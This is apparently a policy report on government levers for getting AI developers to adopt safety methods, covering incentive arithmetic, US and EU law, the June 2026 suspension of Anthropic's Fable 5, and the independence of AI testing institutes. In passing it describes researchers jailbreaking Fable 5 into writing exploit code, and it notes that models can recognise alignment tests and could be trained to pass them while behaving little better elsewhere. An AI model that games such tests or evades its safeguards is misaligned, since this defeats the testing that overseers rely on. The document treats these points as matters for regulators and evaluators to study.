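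An AI institute could avoid some of these problems by planning its own comparison. Half a dozen frontier developers would be too few and too different from one another for this. But suppose 200 smaller companies that adapt open-weight models asked for help and the institute had staff to visit only 50 that year. It could choose the 50 at random and later run the same tests on the products of all 200.

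## What makes an unwilling developer adopt a safety method

A developer can know that a safety method works and still leave it out, as many mine owners did with rock dust. If a developer cares only about money, it gains by adopting a method when

B + R + qF > C

*B* is the developer's own benefit from the method, such as extra sales, and *R* is any reward that someone else offers for using it. *F* is the penalty for refusing, and *q* is the chance of being caught and penalized. *C* is the full cost of the method, including delay and lost customers.

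Suppose a filter would cost a developer $20 million and bring in $5 million of extra business. Nobody offers a reward, so installing it would lose the company $15 million. The law sets a fine of 3% of yearly turnover, and the company turns over $10 billion, so *F* is $300 million. The developer gains by installing the filter only if 300*q* is more than 15, so *q* must exceed 5%.

Even a *q* of 5% can be hard to reach. Say there is a 30% chance that anyone notices the missing filter, a 50% chance that the regulator can then prove a violation, and a 30% chance that it imposes the full fine. Then *q*, the chance of the full fine, is only 4.5%, so the developer still saves money by refusing.

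*C* depends on what competitors do, so rivalry can change the result. If $12 million of the $20 million is business the developer would lose to rivals that don't install the filter, a law that makes every rival install it cuts the cost to $8 million. The gap is then $3 million, and any *q* above 1% closes it. A rule that binds everyone therefore needs much less enforcement than pressure on a single company, provided each developer believes the others will comply.

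The condition also leaves out developers' beliefs and much of the effect of reputation. Some developers pay for expensive methods because their leaders or staff believe in them, and a scandal can cost a company far more than a fine. Many companies obey a clear law without calculating their chance of being penalized. The calculation counts harm to strangers only if a court, a customer or a regulator makes the developer pay for it.

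### Publishing results by company

Governments can raise *B* cheaply by publishing how each company's products did in the same test. Customers, investors and potential recruits can then favour the safer developer. An institute can test a released model through an ordinary account, just as the American road safety agency bought its cars from dealers. But the institute needs the company's help to test the model with its filters off.

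There is little evidence yet that published scores have changed AI developers' behaviour. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point to an older example, Ranking Digital Rights, which has scored telecommunications and technology companies since 2015 on how well they respect users' rights. A researcher who reviewed the project's documents and interviewed people at companies and campaign groups found that its scores had helped social movements. They were easy to understand, and newspapers wanted to print them. Published AI results may likewise affect companies more through campaigners and the press than through customers, who seldom suffer the harm themselves.

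Someone other than the companies has to choose what to publish. All 16 companies that Wang and colleagues studied described what their models could do, which helps sell the models, but only two had published evidence of red-teaming that covered every kind of risk they had promised to examine.

### Purchasing conditions

A government can also reward developers that use a method by buying only from them. In the example, a contract would have to bring in at least $15 million of profit to close the gap. At a 10% profit margin, that requires a contract worth at least $150 million. Few agencies spend that much on one model, so several would have to set the same condition.

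According to the Congressional Research Service, President Trump told US national security agencies in June 2026 to make sure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Much of the purpose of alignment methods is to produce these qualities, but a supplier can simply claim all four unless the agency also names a test. California has begun to set up a certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites the scheme as an example of how a standard for one group of suppliers can soon shape what other buyers expect. It is too early to tell whether either measure will change how any developer trains its models.

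A developer can also meet a purchasing condition only in the version it sells to the government. To prevent this, the government would have to write the developer's other products into the contract, and would probably have to pay more.

Government buyers don't always want more safety restrictions. In February 2026 the US Department of War (the Defense Department) designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The two had been arguing over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the designation legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court that June. Whatever the court decides, other developers have seen that they can lose a very large customer over their restrictions.

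### What companies did about their pledges

Sixteen companies signed up to eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers. The whole team settled the rest.

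The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, did worst with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their models' weights from theft, with an average of 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements with the US institute. All 16 companies earned credit for joining a forum for sharing information, because they belonged to the institute's consortium. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members shared information about risks there.

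A company could score low without breaking its word, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish what they did. Some had good reason not to disclose how they guard their weights, and several signatories mainly used other companies' models, so they had few weights to protect. A company could also score high for work it had planned to do anyway, so a high score doesn't show that the pledge made a difference. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges state what evidence would count as keeping them, and that companies report on their progress, for instance after six months.

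The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, mostly ignores that advice. Each company promises to:

- monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from breaking into other systems
- have an internal team check that the controls work
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check them too
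- give an independent committee of its board the job of receiving the reports and making sure that the company fixes any problems

The board committee is the easiest of these promises to check, because a company can name its members. The accord is harder to use against a company that has an auditor but gives the auditor little to examine. The accord fits on one page, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes, and it doesn't define an adequate control or set a date for reporting. According to Business Standard, the signatories are to write standards together at regular meetings.

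*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirement and that Trump called it "morally binding". So *F* is close to zero, apart from embarrassment and the risk of a consumer protection case if a company lies about an audit. The signatories did agree that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

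### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million have the strictest duties. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which raises *q* because staff often know about a problem before any regulator does.

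Under SB 53, the attorney general of California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That would not persuade the developer in the example, which saves $15 million by refusing, even if it were certain to be caught. SB 53 also doesn't require the filter. It lets the state fine a company for ignoring its own safety plan, and most of the largest developers had already published such plans.

Much then depends on how a company words its plan. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own plan called for. OpenAI denied it, and the dispute was partly about an ambiguous sentence in the plan. A developer can try to avoid such disputes by weakening its promises as well as by making them clearer.

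New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely resembles California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state legislature passed a much stronger bill in 2025, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban.

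Illinois will require audits from 2028, whereas California only asks developers to describe how they use outside assessors. Audits should raise *q*, since an auditor can discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. But if auditors only compare a company's conduct with its own plan, a company with an undemanding plan will pass easily.

Federal politics may weaken all three laws. Ropes & Gray notes that Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state regulation of AI, and that the White House proposed a single national standard the following March. A developer that expects Congress or a court to remove a state law has less reason to spend money on complying with it.

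### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must test them, assess and reduce risks serious enough to affect the whole Union, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

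Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, and if those don't show whether a developer is complying, its AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists. It can ask for access through an API or deeper access, including to source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

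The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine developers for refusing access as well as for breaking the safety duties, so a developer can't avoid a fine by keeping testers out. With a fine of 3%, the figure used in the example at the start of this section, a modest chance of enforcement can be enough to make an unwilling developer adopt a safety method, while California's maximum fine would be too small even with perfect enforcement.

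The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security covers four main dangers: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs the Code promises to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, test the model against that level, and send the AI Office a report before release.

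Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that follows it has a recognised way to show that it obeys the Act, and the Commission must consider such commitments when it sets a fine. Developers that don't sign have to prove their compliance some other way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. These decisions came a year before the Commission could fine anyone, so the prospect of enforcement probably already had some effect. But delaying a profitable model because of the Code will be much harder for developers than signing it was, and the Commission has had only a few months to show how it will respond if one refuses to delay.

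### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that customers were already using, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released them on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Anthropic offered the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software weaknesses and, in one case, write code to show how to exploit one.

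The two sides disagree about how serious this was. Rozenshtein writes that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the technique was narrow and had revealed only minor, already known weaknesses that other public models could also find.

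On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to give foreign nationals access to either model, anywhere in the world, without a licence from his department. He threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

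Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence to export something. The department had mostly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Lutnick cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, and 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technology.

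The regulation names countries such as Russia and China, but Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals from every country. It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as exporting it. A customer gets answers but never receives the weights, and the department had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The government's best reply is probably that access allows distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June.

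Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick what tests he relied on, whether he had applied the same standard to other models, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. Their letter, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), asked for answers by 26 June. That day Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

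The suspension made Anthropic change a safeguard quickly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to some future models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for the testers' research. Losing a product can cost a company far more than a fine. If a model earned $10 million a day, 18 days without it would cost $180 million.

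It is much less clear whether the new filter made anyone safer. Anthropic reports that every other model it tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit. It also admits that the filter blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but outsiders can't check its account against Lutnick's letter, which gave no technical reasons.

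The role of the US institute, then called CAISI, is also unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the model's risks. When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the institute, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic reports that the institute's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Without a public report, outsiders cannot tell whether the institute's tests supported the suspension.

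Kessler also said that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the voluntary procedure in Executive Order 14409. Developers that decline to take part therefore face a very large *F* and have no published rule from which to estimate *q*. This threat may make them cooperate, but they still wouldn't know which safeguards would be good enough. It may also discourage people from reporting flaws. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and a report by Amazon's researchers led to a worldwide shutdown of Anthropic's best models. Another company in Amazon's position might choose not to report a flaw.

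### Disclosure, testing and required methods

Suppose a developer's filter stops only 60% of attempts to get help with malware. A duty to disclose would make the developer publish that figure but still let it release the model. A duty to be tested would also make it let outsiders check the figure, and they may find that the filter stops only 40%. A law that required a result, such as stopping 95% of attempts, would force the developer to improve the filter or hold the model back. A law that required a particular method would make the developer install a named type of filter even if something else worked better.

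The laws of California and New York mainly require disclosure, while EU law also requires testing and imposes a general duty to reduce serious risks. None requires a particular alignment method. Companies sometimes want firmer rules. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" two days before Lutnick's letter.

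The usual objection to mandates is that they lock in immature methods. Wang and colleagues accept that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches. Anthropic needed that freedom when government testers got past its jailbreak filters and it had to redesign them. If a law had required the early design, Anthropic might have had to ask legislators for permission to replace it. Other developers would have had to copy a filter with known faults, and after an accident they could have defended themselves by saying they had obeyed the law.

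Legislators can avoid this by setting the outcome and letting developers choose how to reach it. A law could require that a skilled team working for 100 hours get no useful help from a model with an attack on a power grid. A developer could meet this requirement with a filter, account checks, or by keeping the relevant knowledge out of the model, and change methods as better ones appeared. Congress did something similar when it set how incombustible the dust in coal mines had to be.

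A law that requires a safety outcome is only as good as the test used to check it. Red-teaming is probably good enough to support a legal standard for safeguards against misuse, if the regulator keeps changing the attacks. Alignment tests aren't good enough yet. Models can recognise many of them, and testers would need about 30,000 independent trials with no misbehaviour to show that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in 10,000 trials. If a law required a certain score on such a test, developers might train their models to behave well in the test but little better anywhere else.

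For alignment, requiring developers to disclose their methods and submit to testing is currently easier to defend than requiring a particular score. Rules could make developers say which alignment methods they used, give testers versions of the model from before and after that training, and report cases in which the model acted against instructions. There is a better case for requiring a few simple precautions that are useful however models are trained, such as keeping logs of what agents do and isolating them during hacking tests.

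### Developers abroad and open weights

A government can pressure a foreign developer only if the developer wants something the government controls, such as access to its market. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model on the EU market, and a developer based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU. If the developer has no property there, the European Commission may struggle to collect a fine, so exclusion from the market is the more credible threat. A developer might pay $20 million for a filter to keep European customers who bring in $200 million a year, but it might leave the market if they brought in only $5 million.

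American export controls restrict what American companies can offer abroad, so they do little to make a foreign developer more careful. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that such controls can't stop frontier AI from spreading, but that the United States could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition. The suspension of Fable 5 supports their first point. Anthropic found that other models could write the same exploit. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and Lutnick's order did nothing to limit its use.

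Computing power may be a better way to influence developers abroad, since many need advanced American chips. In principle a government could offer chips on condition that a developer used certain safety methods. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a Commerce Department rule, issued in November 2026, that restricts how much computing power data centres anywhere can provide to companies with headquarters in China. The rule has no such safety condition, so a Chinese developer faces the same limits however careful it is. The rule also raises much the same legal question as the Fable 5 order. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its export rules.

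Open-weight models are even harder to control, because an order like the one against Fable 5 would not affect copies people had already downloaded. American export rules also generally exempt software that is already widely available.

Legal duties on open-weight developers therefore have to apply before release, and the tests have to cover how the model behaves after someone retrains it to stop refusing. The EU exempts open-weight developers from some paperwork, unless their model is capable enough to pose a serious risk to the Union. The Commission's guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as its new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so someone who does this and shares the result usually escapes the developer's duties. Regulators could still require the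 large cloud companies that run open-weight models for paying customers to add their own filters, but this wouldn't affect anyone who runs a model on private hardware.

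## Funding, staff and independence

Most ways to pressure an unwilling developer depend on test results that customers, regulators and courts can trust. To keep producing such results, an institute needs steady money, computing power, staff skilled enough to be hired by the companies it tests, a legal basis that can outlast a change of government, and the right to publish. UK AISI is better off than CAISSI on most of these, but ministers could take away much of what it has.

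### What the two institutes have

| | UK AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Money per year | Roughly $80–90 million | $10 million from Congress, about $5 million from a loan |
| Computing power | Priority on national supercomputers, promised in 2023 | Anthropic has promised some for research |
| Staff | More than three times as many as CAISSI | A small team |
| Legal basis | Part of a government department, with no law of its own | Part of NIST, with no law of its own |
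| Publishing | Publishes tests of named models, but has no legal duty to | Publishes guidance; officials reportedly paused its reports on models |

The British figures for money and staff are based on journalists' comparisons with CAISSI. The Associated Press report on ABC News puts CAISSI's yearly allocation at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in July 2026, counts about $15 million for the year because it includes a $10 million federal loan spread over two years. It puts British funding at almost six times that total, which roughly agrees with the Associated Press comparison. The loan provides a third of CAISSI's money for the year, and that money will run out unless Congress replaces it. Specialists with secure jobs have little reason to leave them for posts funded for only a year or two.

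Small tests are cheap, but detecting rare failures requires large, expensive ones. UK AISI allowed models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its simulated attacks. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, each attempt would cost up to $1,000. To show that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in 10,000 such runs, testers would need about 30,000 runs, which would cost up to $30 million, twice CAISSI's budget for the year. National supercomputers help institutes test open-weight models and do their own research. Closed models normally run on their developer's computers, so institutes have to pay the developer or accept free use.

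Staff are expensive because AI companies want the same people. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the median American professor of philosophy, political science or economics earns between $80,000 and $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. If each tester cost $300,000 a year, 50 of them would use up CAISSI's $15 million. Some people take the lower pay anyway. Paul Christiano, who once led work on alignment at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July.

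The difference in resources may already affect how many vulnerabilities each institute finds. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's account of Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. However, companies choose which findings to credit, and CAISI may have reported others in classified settings. CAISI did find two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

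No law sets out either institute's job. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) described the American institute as a temporary arrangement within NIST and urged Congress to make it permanent. Bills to do so are before Congress or in draft. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in late 2024 that he planned to make the British institute independent of ministers by law, but it is still part of a government department.

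### CAISSI in 2026

Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, started as CAISI's director on Monday 20 April and lost the job that Thursday. The Commerce Department confirmed the change, and an official said the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in President Trump's first term, replaced Burns.

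The department did not say why Burns left. According to Slashdot's summary, *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), unnamed sources told The Washington Post that the White House had forced him out. Two of them said officials were worried about his time at Anthropic, and one said some senior White House figures had not known in advance that he had been selected. The concern about Anthropic is a plausible explanation because the company was then fighting the Defense Department over military use of its models.

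On 9 June, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out Executive Order 14409. The officials included the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, according to the report, which Gizmodo relays in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, saying that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

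Members of Congress from both parties objected. In a letter dated 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (U.S. Senate, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

Fall resigned after about three months in the job, and the resignation became public on 20 July. A Commerce spokesperson confirmed that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as CAISI's acting director, according to The Daily Signal's *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* (2026). The administration gave no reason for the departure. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the White House had just left CAISI off the list of participants in Gold Eagle, its new programme for coordinating reports of software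 vulnerabilities.

In August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies the Chinese Communist Party, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain why CAISI had lost both directors, why the reports were blocked, and why documents about testing agreements were removed from CAISI's website. Khanna (2026) also objected that CAISI had stopped reporting how much Chinese models repeat official propaganda. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study this and publish the results "as appropriate".

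The halt appears to have covered some or most reports about particular models, but not all publishing. Khanna's letter quotes an assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, that CAISI and UK AISI released in July. The two institutes reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting offensive cyber operations. On 24 November, CAISI also invited comments on new guidance for measuring uplift.

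CAISI became CAISSI between Khanna's letter of 13 August and 12 October, when Reuters used the new name. Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate the government's work on AI. The force reports directly to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

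A move towards the White House is less certain. On 12 October, the technology news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials there. In a Reuters summary carried by CNA, an unnamed White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. The three would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had reportedly invited about six months earlier to help manage CAISSI.

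The Associated Press, citing two unnamed former officials, reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the same change that The Information reported, but an informal reporting line is a smaller step than a transfer. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI, which still had no permanent director.

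### More influence or less independence

Critics fear that officials close to the president could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and draws attention away from privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration's cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests made its oversight of AI hard to trust.

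Others expect CAISSI to gain prominence and perhaps money, and the events of June give them a reasonable argument. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government suspended it. But an institute can be independent and still have no influence. According to Transformer, CAISI's evaluations had little effect on the outcome, which depended more on a contest among the president's advisers.

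Both sides could be right. According to Hashim, the offices led by Cairncross and Kratsios also reportedly told OpenAI in June to hold back GPT-5.6. If the two men supervise CAISSI's leaders, they will manage people whose tests could show that one of their own decisions was wrong.

Britain's example suggests that an institute can have access to political leaders and still publish its work. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, but the institute still published a detailed account of its own failures in July. Publishing a finding that embarrassed the head of government would be a harder test for either institute.

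### Dependence on companies for access

An institute that needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. METR and Redwood Research admitted that they feared discouraging future invitations, and that this affected how they wrote up OpenAI's hacking incident. No published evidence shows that UK AISI or CAISSI has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would struggle to notice if either had. Private evaluators add to the pressure, because a company that dislikes an institute's questions can say that someone else is already checking its models.

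Funding can also weaken an institute's independence from developers. OpenAI and Microsoft help pay for the alignment grants that UK AISI organises, and OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more support. That request may well serve the public, because more public money would make CAISI less dependent on free computing power from developers. But an institute that relies on a company's lobbying for its budget has another reason not to offend that company.

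A legal right to test models would remove most of an institute's dependence on developers for access. Without one, an institute could publish a record for each model that shows when it asked for access, how long it got, whether the developer switched off the safeguards, and what the developer asked it to leave out of its report. These records would put pressure on a company that allowed three days of testing to explain why a rival had allowed 30.

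### Staff who move between institutes and companies

Most people who understand frontier models learned about them at the companies that build them, and many can expect to work there again. A tester who hopes to work for a developer may write a gentler report, perhaps without noticing. Hashim compares this to the long-standing worry about regulators who move between government and the industries they regulate. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, criticised Burns's dismissal in April and joined OpenAI in June.

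The concern extends to people with indirect ties to a company. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Jason Matheny, a technology adviser to President Biden, used a law on temporary transfers to hire a colleague for work on AI policy. Some people called this a conflict of interest because both had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. The hiring took place in the White House before the American institute existed, so it is not evidence about the institute's own tests, but it shows how easily opponents can use such ties to discredit a body's work.

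Refusing to hire anyone from a frontier company would be a poor solution, because the institute would lose many of the people best able to find faults. Burns gave up valuable Anthropic shares to take the job, according to Ball. If officials removed him only because of his former employer, they lost his expertise even though he had already dealt with the most obvious conflict of interest.

Narrower rules would work better. They could require staff to sell their shares in AI developers, stay out of tests of a former employer's models for two years, and wait six months or a year before joining a company they had tested. American law already bars federal employees from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. The waiting period is the hardest part, since a long one would put off applicants who already have to accept lower pay. An institute could pay former staff while they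 wait, but the British institute could afford this more easily than the American one.

### Governments that change the mission

When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. But the government added a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Brookings welcomed the new name because it shifted attention from fears about AI escaping human control, which Brookings considered speculative, to crime and national security.

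Kyle's assurance was mostly right. The institute still tests frontier models and publishes the results, and it has expanded its research on alignment, a subject that fits its old name better than its new one. But ministers dropped bias, one of its early priorities, without asking Parliament, and they could drop alignment the same way.

The American institute changed more sharply when it was renamed in June 2025. Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" for too long and that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. He kept the institute's testing role but also gave it the job of promoting American innovation. The reported order to stop publishing is more serious than either change of focus. An institute that covers fewer subjects can still report its findings honestly to the public, but if it can't publish, it has to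 rely on officials to act on them.

A statute could define the institute's purpose, so that a minister would need new legislation to remove a subject from its remit. It could also give the director a fixed term of perhaps five years, long enough to outlast most governments' first reaction to an unwelcome report, and allow dismissal only for stated reasons such as misconduct. Funding the institute for several years at a time would make it harder to punish through its budget. These measures would not protect it completely. Congress created the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) by statute, but still cut its budget after surgeons objected to its advice.

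A president can also ignore the rules. American law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without doing so. A judge later found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the inspectors. A similar rule for an AI institute's director would make a dismissal more embarrassing and might force the government to give its reasons, but it might not prevent the dismissal.

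### Keeping dangerous findings secret

Some results should stay secret, such as a working method for getting a model to design a pathogen. But officials can cite danger to hide a result that embarrasses them, and outsiders can't tell whether the secrecy is justified without seeing the result.

Secrecy also hurts companies. In a letter of 3 August published by the U.S. Senate (2026), five Democratic senators argued that customers who can't predict when the government will restrict an American model may choose a Chinese one instead. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price had roughly doubled after the suspension of Fable 5. Many things affect a share price, so this is weak evidence, but the worry is reasonable. The senators asked the administration to explain how it distinguishes an isolated jailbreak or a repairable fault from an ability that makes a model too dangerous. They wanted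 an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary.

An institute could split its own reports in the same way. It can almost always say which version of a model it tested, for how long, and for what kinds of danger. It can usually give the main conclusion, as the two institutes did when they reported that Kimi K3's safeguards had failed but didn't publish instructions for an attack. It can withhold the details of a weakness until the developer has fixed it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in software, normally gives the maker 90 days before it publishes the details. A deadline like that works for a flaw in a filter that runs on a company's own computers. It works less well for open-weight models, since people can keep using the old copies, and it doesn't work for weapons knowledge, which may have to stay classified for decades.

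Selective publishing can mislead people even if every published report is accurate. Suppose a Chinese model helps with 60% of harmful requests and an American model with 55%. If CAISI publishes only the first figure, readers may conclude that the American model is much safer. This is a particular problem for CAISI because its job includes comparing American systems with those of adversaries. To avoid it, CAISI could decide before each test what kind of summary it will publish, and apply the same rule to models from every country.

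A legal duty to publish would need an exception for dangerous findings, and someone outside the institute's chain of command should check how officials use that exception. The director might have to release a summary within 60 days of finishing a test, or give written reasons for withholding it to a committee of legislators cleared to read the full report. Legislators with few technical advisers could miss a bad excuse, so the committee would need its own expert. The institute would also publish the number of reports it had withheld, because an official would find it much harder to suppress a report that people outside the government knew existed.

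## Proposed designs for stronger institutes

A fixed term for the director and a duty to publish would protect an institute without expanding its role. Most reform proposals go further and change who tests frontier models, who pays for the tests and what happens after a bad result. Few give the tester both power over developers and independence from the government in office.

### A larger national institute

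The simplest proposal is to give the American institute, CAISSI, much more money and direct access to the president. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo that uses figures from mid-2025, calls the enlarged body CAISI+, because CAISSI was then named CAISI. CAISI+ would test models, fund research on alignment and security, and assess emergencies. By law, its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risk, with the right to put warnings in the president's daily intelligence briefing and to call emergency meetings of senior security officials.

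The memo estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, about four to ten times CAISI's current funding. Congress would pay for most of it. The memo also suggests that partnerships with technology companies could cover some of the cost, but this would make the institute depend more on the companies it tests.

Some of the set-up money would buy a secure computer cluster where testers could keep a model's weights. It could be fairly small, with 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one version of Llama 3.1. Securing the cluster would be much harder than supplying the chips, because it would have no connection to outside networks and would have to withstand attacks by foreign governments. Researchers cited in the memo think no existing data centre or AI company could withstand such attacks. If nobody built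 a secure enough cluster in time, the institute could not safely hold the weights of the most capable models.

CAISI+ would start with no new legal powers. The White House would study whether the institute needed the right to test models or to demand documents after an accident, and report to Congress. This is a serious weakness, because a developer could still turn the institute away even if its budget rose from $15 million to $150 million. The memo argues that existing powers may be enough for the institute's main work, and that CAISI's rigorous evaluations have already earned it credibility with companies. They have, but that credibility did not protect it from the White House. The memo aimed for full operation by early 2027, but CAISI lost two directors in 2026.

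### OpenAI's blueprint

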